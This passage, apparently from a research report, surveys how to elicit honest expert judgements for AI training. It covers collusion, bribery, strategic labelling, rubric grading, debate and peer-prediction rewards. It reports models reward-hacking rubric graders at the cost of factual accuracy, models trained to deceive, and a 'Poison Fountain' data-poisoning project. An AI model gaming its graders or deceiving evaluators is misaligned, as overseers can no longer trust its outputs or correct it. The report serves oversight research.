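Some disputes have no clear right answer. In June 2026, a market with more than $60 million in trades depended on whether the company Strategy had sold bitcoin by 31 May. It had sold some before the deadline but announced the sale on 1 June, and the rules did not settle which date counted, according to The Defiant's *$60M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale* (2026). Dina (2026) reported in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* that another market, with $345 million at stake, stalled over whether an interim deal with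 Iran was a "permanent" peace. Like the psychiatrists with rival standards, the voters in these disputes needed a clearer question before anyone could fairly punish them for a wrong answer.

Where there is a right answer, Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who doubts a vote post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer, who can confiscate the stakes of dishonest voters. For this to deter manipulation, the stakes behind a vote must satisfy

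total stake × share of votes needed to win ≥ gain from a false result.

If a false result is worth $650,000 and it takes 65% of votes to decide, voters must stake at least $1 million. Liu and colleagues applied this test to 3,029 past disputes and found that UMA's voters had too little at stake in 24. They calculate that in the remaining markets, rewards of at most about $480 would attract enough voters 99% of the time, even if checking the facts cost each voter $4 on average. Collusion looks cheap to prevent only because a trusted reviewer backs up the vote. In August 2025, UMA took the simpler step of restricting proposals to 37 vetted accounts, according to Yellow's *Polymarket's $7M Ukraine Ghost Returns As Israel Bet Sparks Outrage*.

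With a closed panel of doctors, the buyer can check medical licences, give each doctor one vote and exclude anyone with a stake in the result. Far less money is also at stake in each verdict than in these votes. These cases are therefore weak evidence about how often doctors would collude, but good evidence that a penalty for being in the minority does not keep a vote honest.

### A bribe that costs nothing

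In 2015 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described another weakness of matching games, which he called the P + epsilon attack. Suppose each voter earns $10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. A briber promises $11 to each voter who chooses the false answer, but only if the true answer wins.

| | Most others vote true | Most others vote false |
|---|---|---|
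| She votes true | $10 | $0 |
| She votes false | $11 from the briber | $10 |

Voting for the false answer now pays more, whatever the others do. If everyone does so, the false answer wins and the briber owes nothing. The name comes from the bribe, which is the normal payment P plus a small amount, epsilon.

The attack needs a believable promise and enough money to back it. With 1,000 voters, the true answer can win only if at most 499 vote false, so the briber must be able to pay up to $5,489. If 400 take the offer and the truth wins, the briber owes $4,400. Token holders may also refuse the bribe because a corrupt result could make their tokens less valuable.

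Doctors paid for matching colleagues face the same payoffs, but a briber would have to identify them and verify their votes, and the doctors would be risking their careers. Audits weaken the attack further. If the buyer pays $10 for a verdict that an audit finds correct, however the majority votes, the briber can no longer get the false votes for free and must pay each doctor more than $10.

### Reviewer rings

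Academic peer review is the closest case to a panel of specialists, because its reviewers are experts whom the organisers can identify. Large computer science conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want to review. In a collusion ring, members bid for each other's papers regardless of expertise and then praise them regardless of quality. *What Can Natural Language Processing Do for Peer Review?* (2024) calls such rings a grave concern and cites reports that they are becoming more common. Professional standing evidently does not prevent collusion, although nobody knows how common it is.

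Organisers can require each reviewer to bid for at least 20 papers, so that members of a ring cannot bid only for each other's. They can also assign papers partly at random, although some papers then go to less suitable reviewers. If no reviewer has more than a 50% chance of getting a particular paper, and the assignments are independent, two authors who agree to swap reviews will both get each other's paper at most a quarter of the time. *CABAL* (2026), which simulates collusive bidding, describes another defence, which is to avoid assigning people to review each other in a circle. It also cites evidence that abolishing bids would not be enough, because authors can manipulate the software that uses a paper's text to match it to reviewers.

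Strangers can also form collusion rings. *Looking for Bidding Teammates* (2026) models strangers who look for partners with similar interests, since bids outside a reviewer's field would look suspicious. Not every willing reviewer finds a partner, and larger rings are harder to complete. Detecting rings from bids alone risks false accusations, which *On the Detection of Reviewer-Author Collusion Rings From Paper Bidding* (2024) warns can damage an honest reviewer's reputation. Similarly, a doctor could be falsely accused of copying a chatbot because their verdicts happen to resemble its answers.

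Reviewers in a collusion ring benefit because they help decide whether each other's papers are accepted. Two doctors who independently judge a model's answers can't trade favours this way. But data suppliers also have contractors review each other's rubrics, and a contractor whose rubric fails may lose the project. Those contractors have the same reason to approve each other's work, so a supplier should assign reviews at random and never let two people review each other.

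## Experts who want to influence what the model learns

Colluding experts want more money, but other experts may care more about what the model learns from them. A spinal surgeon might want it to recommend operations more often, and a campaigner might want it to favour one party's arguments. A cardiologist who advises a drug company has a commercial reason to favour that company's product. A translator who expects the model to replace her may want it to stay bad at translation.

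A surgeon misreports if she gives an answer a higher score than she thinks it deserves in order to move the model further toward her view. If she sincerely rates operations highly, she is not misreporting, however much her colleagues disagree.

### Why payment theory leaves this motive out

Research on peer prediction assumes that people care only about the payment, not about how their information is used, as *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out. This assumption rules out cases like the one in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, where a diner misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business.

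Assuming that experts care only about money makes the buyer's problem easier, because a small difference in pay is then enough to make honesty an expert's best choice. If she also cares what the model learns, the extra pay for honesty has to exceed what influencing the model is worth to her, and the buyer doesn't know that amount.

Even a proper scoring rule is weak against this motive, because small lies cost little. Suppose a buyer pays a doctor $100 times the quadratic score, and each percentage point she adds to her reported probability is worth 40 cents to her. If she exaggerates by d points, she gains influence worth $0.40 × d and loses $0.01 × d² in expected pay. She does best by exaggerating by 20 points, which gains her $8 and costs her $4. The buyer would have to pay ten times as much to hold her to two points.

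### Three experts and one score

Three experts score an answer 4, 5 and 9 on a scale from 0 to 10, and the developer trains the model on the mean, which is 6. Each expert wants the model to learn a score as close as possible to her own. The third expert can report 10 instead of 9, which raises the mean to 6.33. If the scale had no upper limit, she could report 18 and raise the mean to the 9 she wants.

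The other experts can respond. If the first expert reports 0, the second stays at 5 and the third reports 10, the mean is 5 and no expert can do better by changing only her own report. The developer then records an extreme disagreement that the experts don't have.

If the developer trains on the median instead, the model learns a score of 5. The third expert gains nothing by exaggerating, because the median is 5 whether she reports 9 or 10. She can move it only by reporting less than 5, which moves it away from her own score. The economist Hervé Moulin published the general result in 1980. It holds for any number of experts, provided that each prefers results closer to her own score.

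The drawback is that the median does not reflect how far the third expert's score is from the others. Without her, the mean and the median would both be 4.5. Her honest 9 raises the mean by 1.5 points but the median by only half a point, so useful information is lost if she is the only one who has read the latest trial. The median also wastes information when everyone is honest. If the experts' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the median of three scores is only about as precise as the mean of 2.2 scores.

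Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that using the median does not guarantee honest reports either. In their model, each expert wants her own report to be chosen, so she reports what she expects the median to be. This assumption fits experts who care about their standing with the buyer, while Moulin's result fits those who care about the outcome.

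Another option is to let one randomly chosen expert decide. She has no reason to lie, and in the example the expected score is still 6. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that this method resists manipulation, and that voting on each choice the model faces does too, if the vote counts only which option each expert prefers. Experts can't exaggerate how strongly they feel because the vote doesn't record it. But this also means that an expert who thinks an answer could kill someone counts no more than a colleague who slightly prefers its style.

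### Manipulating comparisons

Experts can also distort comparisons, which developers often collect instead of scores. Research cited in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that standard training on pooled comparisons implicitly uses a voting rule called the Borda count. Under this rule, an answer gets a point each time an expert ranks it above another answer.

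Suppose three doctors rank three answers B, A, C and two rank them A, B, C. If an answer gets two points for each first place and one for each second, B wins by eight points to A's seven. But if the two doctors falsely rank B below C, B falls to six points and A wins. A rule that picks the answer that beats each of the others in a majority vote would still choose B. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) recommends rules of this kind because they are harder to manipulate.

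Kleine Buening and colleagues study what happens after training, when the model chooses its answers using what it learned from all the labellers. They assume that each labeller's satisfaction with an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features. In one of their examples, restated here with two doctors as the labellers, the first cares only about detail and the second only about warnings.

| | Answer A | Answer B |
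|---|---|---|
| Detail | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Warnings | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both doctors are honest | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Total if the first pretends to dislike warnings | 0.50 | 0.75 |

If both doctors are honest, the model learns to give answer A. If the first doctor pretends that warnings bother her as much as detail pleases her, it learns to give answer B, which raises her satisfaction from 0.50 to 0.75 and lowers the second doctor's from 0.50 to zero.

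The damage can be much worse with more labellers. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller can make the learned model almost worthless to the group. In their worst case, a labeller who strongly disagrees with everyone else exaggerates how much she cares about a feature that affects nobody's satisfaction.

### The cost of making lies useless

A training method is strategyproof if each labeller does best by answering honestly, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k labellers can deliver as little as 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction.

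The reason comes from voting theory, where a rule that nobody can manipulate must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options. That voter may want the opposite of what everyone else wants, and both options may be bad. This is a worst case, and labellers who mostly agree would lose far less.

To avoid it, Kleine Buening and colleagues accept a small incentive to lie. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has four steps:

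1. Estimate from each labeller's comparisons how much weight she gives to each feature. (MLE stands for maximum likelihood estimate.)
2. Work out a range of plausible weights around each estimate.
3. Take the median weight across labellers for each feature, for every combination of plausible weights.
4. Choose the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable of these medians.

If n is the number of comparisons per labeller and d the number of features, the most a labeller can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to

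√(d/n).

Collecting four times as many comparisons halves the most a labeller could gain by trying to influence the model, provided that the comparisons cover the model's possible behaviours equally well. With k labellers who each make n comparisons, the bound on the loss in quality has two parts, proportional to √(d/k) and k√(d/n). Adding labellers shrinks the first part but enlarges the second. To halve both, a developer would need four times as many labellers and 64 times as many comparisons from each. The bound is an upper limit on the loss, so the real requirement could be much smaller.

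The guarantee also assumes that the developer can adjust every feature of the model's behaviour independently. But in the two-doctor example, more detail means fewer warnings, as it often would in an answer of limited length. The quality bound also assumes that the median labeller in a large panel is close to the average one. If a minority holds extreme views on one side, as in the scores of 4, 5 and 9, the median and the average can differ even in a large panel. The method is supported by proofs rather than trials with people.

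### Giving accurate experts more weight

Hao and Duan propose changing how much each expert counts. Everyone starts with the same weight and reports probabilities, for example a 70% chance that customers will prefer the first of two answers. The developer later learns what customers preferred and multiplies each expert's weight by

1 − α × (average squared error),

where α controls how fast weights change. This is the quadratic scoring rule, with influence as the reward instead of money. An expert who believes 70% has an expected squared error of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she claims certainty. With five experts and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α at about 0.12, and the honest expert ends with about three times the exaggerator's weight.

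They also prove that the combined forecasts eventually do about as well as the best expert's, but this may take a long time. For five experts, the gap after 100 rounds is guaranteed only to be at most 0.27, which is no use because always reporting 50% gives an error of 0.25. With weekly rounds, that limit would take about 56 years to fall to 0.05. Actual learning could be much faster. The weights behaved as intended in a simulation, but the simulated experts' preferences were random numbers.

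The larger problem is that the developer needs to learn the truth afterwards. In *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), Hao and Duan apply the method to traffic reports, which a navigation company can check against delayed data from road sensors. They acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. If the developer instead estimates reliability from the reports themselves, as Dawid and Skene's method does, experts can increase their weight by siding with the majority.

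The method also assumes that experts want weight for its own sake, but the drug company's adviser wants to use hers to influence what the model learns. If she reports certainty when she is only 70% confident on one item in 50, and is honest on the rest, she loses only about 2% of her weight over 100 rounds. A developer could reduce this risk by tracking accuracy separately for each topic, but would then have fewer outcomes for each estimate.

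### Charging people for their effect on others

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt a classic idea from auction theory, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment. Each participant pays for the harm that her preferences cause everyone else:

charge = others' satisfaction without her − others' satisfaction with her.

Suppose each expert in the three-score example loses $1 for every squared point between the trained score and her true score. Without the third expert, the mean is 4.5 and the other two lose $0.50 in total. With her, the mean is 6 and they lose $5, so she is charged the difference, $4.50. If she reports 10, the mean moves closer to her true score and her loss falls from $9 to $7.11. But her charge rises to $6.72, which leaves her 33 cents worse off.

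This removes the gain from exaggeration while keeping the mean. However, Sun and colleagues designed it for groups that share the cost of a model, such as several hospitals, not for experts whom a developer hires. A developer could deduct the charges from experts' fees, but whoever moves the result most would face the largest deduction. In the example, the first two experts would pay $2 and $0.50, and the third would pay the most even if she is right and the others have missed something.

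The developer must also know how much everyone values every possible result. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025) notes that the classic version requires people to disclose their entire cost functions. An exact calculation would also require training one extra model per participant, to see what the others would have got without that person. Sun and colleagues suggest using saved versions of the model from the main training run, which weakens the guarantee, or stopping the extra runs early.

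They tested the payments on versions of Llama-2 7B, an old language model, with two simulated groups that wanted different things, such as harmlessness and humour. Without the payments, a group could get a model it liked better by overstating its size or its opposition to the other group's wishes. With the payments, groups did best by being honest in every case they tried.

| Method | What the developer must observe | What it assumes experts want |
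|---|---|---|
| Median score | Several experts' scores for the same answer | A result close to their own score |
| Pessimistic Median of MLEs | Many varied comparisons from each expert, and the features that matter to them | A model that behaves as they prefer |
| Accuracy weights | The true outcome, after the experts report | More weight in later rounds |
| Externality payments | Everyone's value for each possible model, including models trained without each person | A model they like, minus what they pay |

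### Honest experts, biased assignments

Even if every expert is honest, whoever assigns the work can influence the model. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows this using existing safety judgements of chatbot replies. In the first test, each of 104 people judged three replies, and each reply had three judges. An assigner used people's past judgements to predict which replies each person would call unsafe, then matched people to replies based on those predictions. Workloads, panel sizes and gender balance stayed the same.

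This raised the share of new replies that the trained model flagged as unsafe by 63 percentage points, compared with assignments that ignored past judgements. The effect was only 5 to 9 points in three other designs, and in one of those it could have been due to chance. In a second task, rating hazards in road videos, the assigner could move the model's scores up or down by about 3.5 points out of 100. Setting some assignments by a rule that ignored judgements reduced the effect.

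These were simulations, and nobody has shown that a data supplier does this. But a supplier that wants a satisfied client could send contested answers to lenient doctors, and none of the methods in the table would detect it. A developer can protect itself by assigning answers to doctors at random.

### What people have actually done

A few searches of news and research found no documented case of a paid expert deliberately slanting AI training data, but they were too limited to rule one out. Slanting is also hard to prove, since a doctor who exaggerates leaves the same record as one with unusual standards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that labellers may be "ideologically motivated" but gives no example.

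The closest documented misconduct is contractors using AI to do their work. In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (September 2026) reported that several had lost their jobs for this. Cox does not suggest that they wanted to change what the model learned.

Some people have announced that they want to damage AI models. A project called Poison Fountain, launched in January 2026, supplies faulty code for website owners to hide in their pages, so that AI companies collect it as training data. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports a source's claim that the project's members work for major American AI companies. The project's effect is unknown, and it targets data from the web, not paid judgements.

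Surveys about workers sabotaging AI are less alarming than they sound. Fortune's *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI* (2026) covers a survey of 2,400 knowledge workers, half of them senior executives, in which 29% of employees admitted sabotaging their company's AI strategy. Of these, 30% gave fear of losing their job as the main reason, which is about 9% of employees. But the survey counted the use of unapproved AI tools as sabotage, and one of the firms behind it, Writer, sells AI to businesses. Workplace Insight's *A third of employees are quietly sabotaging workplace AI* reports that in another survey by the same firms, only about one in ten had lowered the quality of their work, tampered with performance measures or refused to use AI. Neither survey covered training data.

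Experts who fear being replaced may be more likely to withhold knowledge than to give false answers. *Employees Conceal Their Expertise To Ward Off AI Replacement* (Michelle, 2026) reports that workers are keeping expertise from colleagues because they fear their companies will use it to train AI. An expert writing a rubric could similarly leave out a criterion that only a specialist would think of. But many people with this motive seem to do the work properly. The Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them* describes a journalist who spent six months at xAI checking sources and correcting facts that its chatbot, Grok, had made up.

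There is better evidence that specialists slant their judgements when they have a stake in the result. Academics in reviewer rings praise each other's papers to get them accepted, not because anyone pays them for high scores. The token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes often have money on the outcome, and one admitted voting on his own bets. The Polymarket example shows that conflicts of interest can become common when nobody excludes interested judges, but not how many votes they change.

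A developer can ask experts to declare their commercial ties and keep them away from items that affect those interests. It can also test for slanting by showing an expert the same answer weeks later with only the manufacturer's name changed. If a company's adviser gives the answer a 9 when it names the company's drug and a 6 when it names an identical generic, medical standards probably don't explain the difference. The test is less useful for detecting slanting towards a professional doctrine, because a surgeon who sincerely prefers operations will favour them as consistently as one who exaggerates their benefits.

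## Narrower questions and AI help for the expert

Payment rules can make an expert careful and honest, but a question may still be too broad for her to answer competently. A cardiologist who doesn't know what is wrong with a patient may still be certain that it is not heart disease. The buyer can ask her a narrower question or give her AI help with the broad one. Either change also affects which shortcuts are worth taking.

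### Ruling out a single answer

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proposes a way to measure an AI model's accuracy with this kind of partial knowledge. Each question has a fixed list of K possible answers, such as diagnoses, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The buyer picks a specialist at random and asks only whether the answer in her field is correct. If she says yes, the buyer has an ordinary label; if no, a complementary label, which rules out only that answer.

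The buyer then counts how often the model avoids the answer that the specialist ruled out. A correct model always avoids it, but a mistaken one often does too, because it may have picked a different wrong answer. If q is the share of complementary labels that the model avoids, an unbiased estimate of its accuracy is

accuracy = (K − 1)q − (K − 2).

Suppose each question has four possible diagnoses, and the model avoids the rejected one on 180 of 200 questions. Then q is 0.9, and the estimated accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

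Multiplying q by three also triples the effect of luck. To match the precision of n ordinary labels, the buyer needs

n × [1 + (K − 2)/accuracy]

complementary labels. That is about 386 for every 100 ordinary labels in this example, but 7,100 if there are 16 possible answers and the model is right only 20% of the time.

Yin and colleagues estimated a model's accuracy at sorting medical abstracts by disease as 68.8% using complementary labels, 70.4% using ordinary labels, and 69.7% using a weighted combination. For sorting 496 Japanese financial reports into 16 industries, the estimate was 10.8% with complementary labels and 19.4% with ordinary ones, even though there were 15 times as many complementary labels. They also used complementary labels to guide an automatic search for better AI systems, and the systems it found beat hand-designed ones on three tests.

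No specialists took part in these experiments. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from answer keys, so every rejection was correct. They acknowledge that real experts may be biased or unsure and that their fields may overlap. The method also requires a list of answers that includes the right one, and nobody could write such a list for a chatbot's reply to a person in distress.

A narrow question takes less work, but it also makes laziness harder to spot, because the right answer is usually no. A specialist who rejects everything unread is right 75% of the time with four diagnoses and 94% of the time with 16. If every specialist did this, the formula would give every model the same accuracy, which is 25% with four diagnoses. If only a fifth of them did, a model that is right 70% of the time would appear to be right 59% of the time, and the buyer might not notice.

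Audits can still motivate careful reading, but the bonus has to reflect how rare a yes is. Suppose reading takes $20 worth of a specialist's time and makes her always right, and the buyer audits 10% of questions. An equal bonus for every correct answer would cost the buyer an average of $80 per question with four possible answers and $320 with 16. With K possible answers, paying K − 1 times as much for a correct yes as for a correct no lowers the average to $40 in both cases. But an unsure specialist would then say yes whenever she thought the chance that yes was correct was above 1/K, or 25% with four possible answers. Peer prediction would avoid audits, but it needs a second specialist from the same field on each question.

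### Writing criteria and grading against them

A rubric also replaces one broad judgement with several narrow ones. For *PRBench* (2025), a test of financial and legal reasoning, experts wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request and weighted each criterion between −10 and 10. Together the criteria had to cover everything in a perfect response without overlapping, and each had to be clear enough for most readers to agree on whether a response met it. Another expert then reviewed the criteria, and the two agreed on their validity 93.9% of the time.

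An AI grader checks a response against each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, for example, uses

score = (weight of merits present + weight of faults avoided) / total weight,

ignoring minus signs. Suppose a rubric for an answer about chest pain gives 5 points for advising emergency care, 3 for listing warning signs and −2 for suggesting a home remedy. An answer that advises emergency care but does neither of the other things scores (5 + 2)/10, or 0.7.

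When judging a single criterion, AI graders agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. The grader in *MeditronFO* (2026) had a macro-F1 of 0.698 against physicians' verdicts on HealthBench criteria, while the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives met and unmet criteria equal weight. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) reports 0.707 for an older grader, GPT-4.1. The physicians agreed only modestly with each other, which makes these results less reassuring.

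Agreement between AI graders and experts varies with the subject and the wording. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), an AI grader matched an expert's rating 80.1% of the time in a hand-picked sample of 12 cases. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) found that AI graders did worse on expert prompts than on general ones. Narrow criteria can produce much better agreement than a single overall score. In *RubricsTree* (2026), replacing an AI grader's overall score with yes-or-no health criteria raised its intraclass correlation with a panel of six experts from 0.291 to 0.876.

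Correct grades on every criterion don't guarantee that the total matches an expert's overall verdict. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 51 practising lawyers. The researchers had an AI model write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. For each task, a lawyer either scored answers with an expert-written rubric or picked the better of two. Lawyers who compared answers picked the one from the higher level 66.9% of the time. With rubrics, the higher-level answer scored higher 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. Rubrics also took longer, with a median of 4.7 minutes per judgement, compared with 1.9 minutes for picking the better answer.

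The comparison overstates how well lawyers judged when picking between answers, because the better answers were usually longer. Yang and colleagues reversed which answer was longer in 300 more pairs and had lawyers judge them. The researchers estimated that about two thirds of the advantage over chance was associated with length. That would leave comparisons roughly 6 points above chance and rubrics 4, although length may have helped the rubrics too. In legal work, a longer answer may also be better because it covers more exceptions.

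The choice of rubric writer also matters. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) used rubrics by different clinicians to rank the same ten outputs. In the later experiments, the typical rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between two clinicians' rubrics was about 0.4, which means the two rubrics put a pair of outputs in the same order roughly 70% of the time. Rubrics written by an AI model agreed with the clinicians' rubrics at least as well as those agreed with each other.

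### Good scores for bad answers

A rubric can miss a dangerous fault that its writer did not think to list. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) copied AI answers to medical questions and planted one error, such as a wrong dose, in each copy. Twelve clinical reviewers examined 117 of the pairs of original and altered answers, and in 80% of their reviews judged that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment.

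Yet on all three medical tests, the most common result was a tie between the original and the faulty copy. On HealthBench, the original came out ahead 59.9% of the time, counting ties as half, and on HealthBench Professional the result was close to chance. Dosage errors were among the hardest to detect, although the clinicians agreed unanimously that they mattered. A rubric writer can predict that an answer should recommend a drug, but not every wrong dose a model might give.

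Farrow and colleagues then had an AI system check each claim against web searches. In 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, it flagged 78% of the planted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers, and nobody checked how many of those claims were wrong.

Training makes the problem worse, because the model learns what earns points. Models exploit careless AI graders, as an earlier section described, but *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* shows that a good grader is not enough either. Three leading AI models compared a model's answers from before and after it was trained on medical rubrics with a strong grader. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost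 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 8.6% penalised errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should mention is easier than listing every way it could mislead. The judges in this comparison were AI models, so it is unclear how strongly physicians would share their preference.

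Developers have several partial remedies. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, as *InclusionMed* explains. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) removes a random part of the rubric at each training step so that the model cannot rely on a fixed template. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, found that some qualities deteriorated as the total score rose, so they compare answers with each other on each quality separately. They also infer missing criteria from overall preferences between answers. This last step is probably the most useful because it can penalise faults the rubric left out, which removing criteria at random cannot do. However, it brings back the broad judgements that rubrics were meant to replace.

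Rubrics also move the incentive problem from the judge to the rubric's writer. For *Xpertbench* (2026), AI models drafted the rubrics and experts revised them. This saves time, but an expert on flat pay can accept the draft unchanged, and the rubric will omit any danger the AI overlooked. A second expert reviewed each rubric but faced a similar temptation.

A buyer could use planted errors to decide how much to pay an expert for a rubric. The expert would earn a bonus for each planted error that lowers an answer's score under her rubric, much as she would for a correct answer to a gold question. The buyer would also have to deduct money when the rubric lowers the score of a sound answer, since otherwise the expert could earn bonuses by writing criteria that penalise everything.

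### Evidence, advice and debate

AI help can take the form of evidence, a suggested verdict, a critique or a debate between two models. The best results for evidence come from Google DeepMind. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking of 1,918 sentences from AI answers. An AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, and the majority verdict of people recruited through Prolific was right 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

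Leaving those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Giving people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%. When Jain and colleagues also showed the AI's verdict and confidence, people relied on the AI too much. As people became more practised, the evidence stopped helping, and help that suggested an answer began to make them less accurate. Experienced specialists may therefore gain less from help than newcomers, or even do worse with it.

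Advice tends to help when it is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) showed people an AI's two most likely answers to questions it was unsure about, with a short explanation of each. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points where the AI's suggestions were right, but did not improve significantly where the AI was wrong. People with this help did only slightly better than the AI alone, which was right 37.7% of the time. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more accurate when they saw an AI's answer, but adding an explanation did not improve their accuracy further.

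In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this on scientific and technological topics that the judges knew little about. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Each AI had three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI that argued for one assigned answer, right or wrong.

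| Study | Help | Accuracy before or without help | Accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | AI's two likeliest answers | 28.4% | 38.3% |
| *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* | AI's answer | 37.0% | 49.8% |
| Carro and colleagues | Debate between two AIs | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | One AI arguing for an assigned answer | 51.3% | 48.8% |

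*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found the same contrast for claims about COVID-19. Debate made people 6.9 points more accurate, while a single AI adviser made them 1.3 points less accurate. Two studies with similar results make a reasonable case that hearing both sides protects a judge from a persuasive but mistaken adviser. But judges in the study by Carro and colleagues were still wrong about 42% of the time after a debate. When similar judges discussed their verdicts in a group, a judge who was the only one right gave way more often than one who was the only one wrong. Weighted voting worked better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%.

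Critiques have produced smaller gains, though the models tested were older. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025), a small AI model answered 46.1% of questions from a Chinese mathematics exam correctly. People who critiqued its answers judged them correctly 53.1% of the time, and people who assessed the AI's own critiques reached 56.3%. Confidence also rose, but that does not prove the help worked. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people's confidence in their decisions depended more on how certain an AI was than on whether its advice was right. Without an explanation, they rated their confidence at 5.86 out of 7 after correct advice and 5.70 after incorrect advice. Two kinds of explanation did not change their overall confidence.

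There is little evidence from professional work. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied AI help for reviewers checking court claims against people who had not responded. Reviewers became more accurate and caught most of the assistant's mistakes, although they sometimes relied on it too much. That task has a list of requirements to check, such as the date of the last payment. It is much less certain that debate would help a cardiologist choose between two defensible treatments, because the studies of debate used non-specialists and questions with known answers.

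### When the expert defers to the assistant

When the buyer supplies an AI assistant, an expert can openly copy its verdicts, as the contractors in an earlier section did secretly, and she has a financial reason to. Suppose the assistant is right 85% of the time, and a doctor who also reads the answer carefully can raise that to 88%. With 10% of items audited, the bonus would have to be about $6,700 to cover her $20 worth of reading, compared with $800 without the assistant. The panel's verdicts become more accurate, but the buyer pays far more for each independent human check.

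Peer prediction rewards this deference just as it rewards secret copying. The buyer also cannot assume a doctor will notice when the assistant is wrong. In the baseline test by Xu and colleagues, people were right and the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of questions. *Confirmation bias* (2025) concludes that it is hard to help judges who can see the output of an AI they know is usually right.

The buyer can keep the doctor from copying a verdict by showing her only evidence, or by asking for her own verdict first and paying for that one. A debate also gives her no single answer to copy, although she could still skim it and choose the more fluent side.

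If the buyer wants to show verdicts, gold questions can reveal who is deferring. The buyer would attach a wrong suggestion to half of them and a right one to the rest. A doctor who always accepted the suggestion, or always rejected it, would then be right only half the time. If gold questions make up a tenth of the items and a careful doctor still gets 75% of them right, the necessary bonus falls back to $800. The wrong suggestions would not contaminate the training data, because the buyer already knows the answers to those questions. But a doctor who discovers the wrong suggestions may stop trusting the assistant on ordinary items, where it is usually right.

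## Scoring AI models by peer prediction

Peer prediction can also work without human experts. A developer can score AI models' answers by comparing them with each other, then use the score as a training reward. Training makes high-scoring answers more common, so the score takes the place of a payment. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) proposed a reward of this kind based on Kong's determinant rule. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested a different reward on models that had been set up to deceive.

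### Using one answer to predict another

Their method scores one model's answer, the source, by how much it helps predict the answer of a second model, the target. A third model makes the prediction twice, once without seeing the source's answer and once after seeing it. Qiu and colleagues call this third model the "expert", but it is not a human specialist and is often much weaker than the other two, so "predictor" is a clearer name. The score is

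log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

Averaged over many questions, this estimates the mutual information between the two models' answers.

In slides for the ICLR conference, Qiu and colleagues introduce the idea by asking how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is four, rather than the obvious three, because going around the large circle adds a turn.

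Suppose the predictor starts with a 60% chance that the target will answer three and a 40% chance that it will answer four. If the source answers three, the predictor raises the chance of three to 80%. If the source answers four, it lowers that chance to 30%. The source's scores are then:

| Source's answer | Target answers three | Target answers four |
|---|---|---|
| Three | ln(0.8/0.6) = 0.29 | ln(0.2/0.4) = −0.69 |
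| Four | ln(0.3/0.6) = −0.69 | ln(0.7/0.4) = 0.56 |

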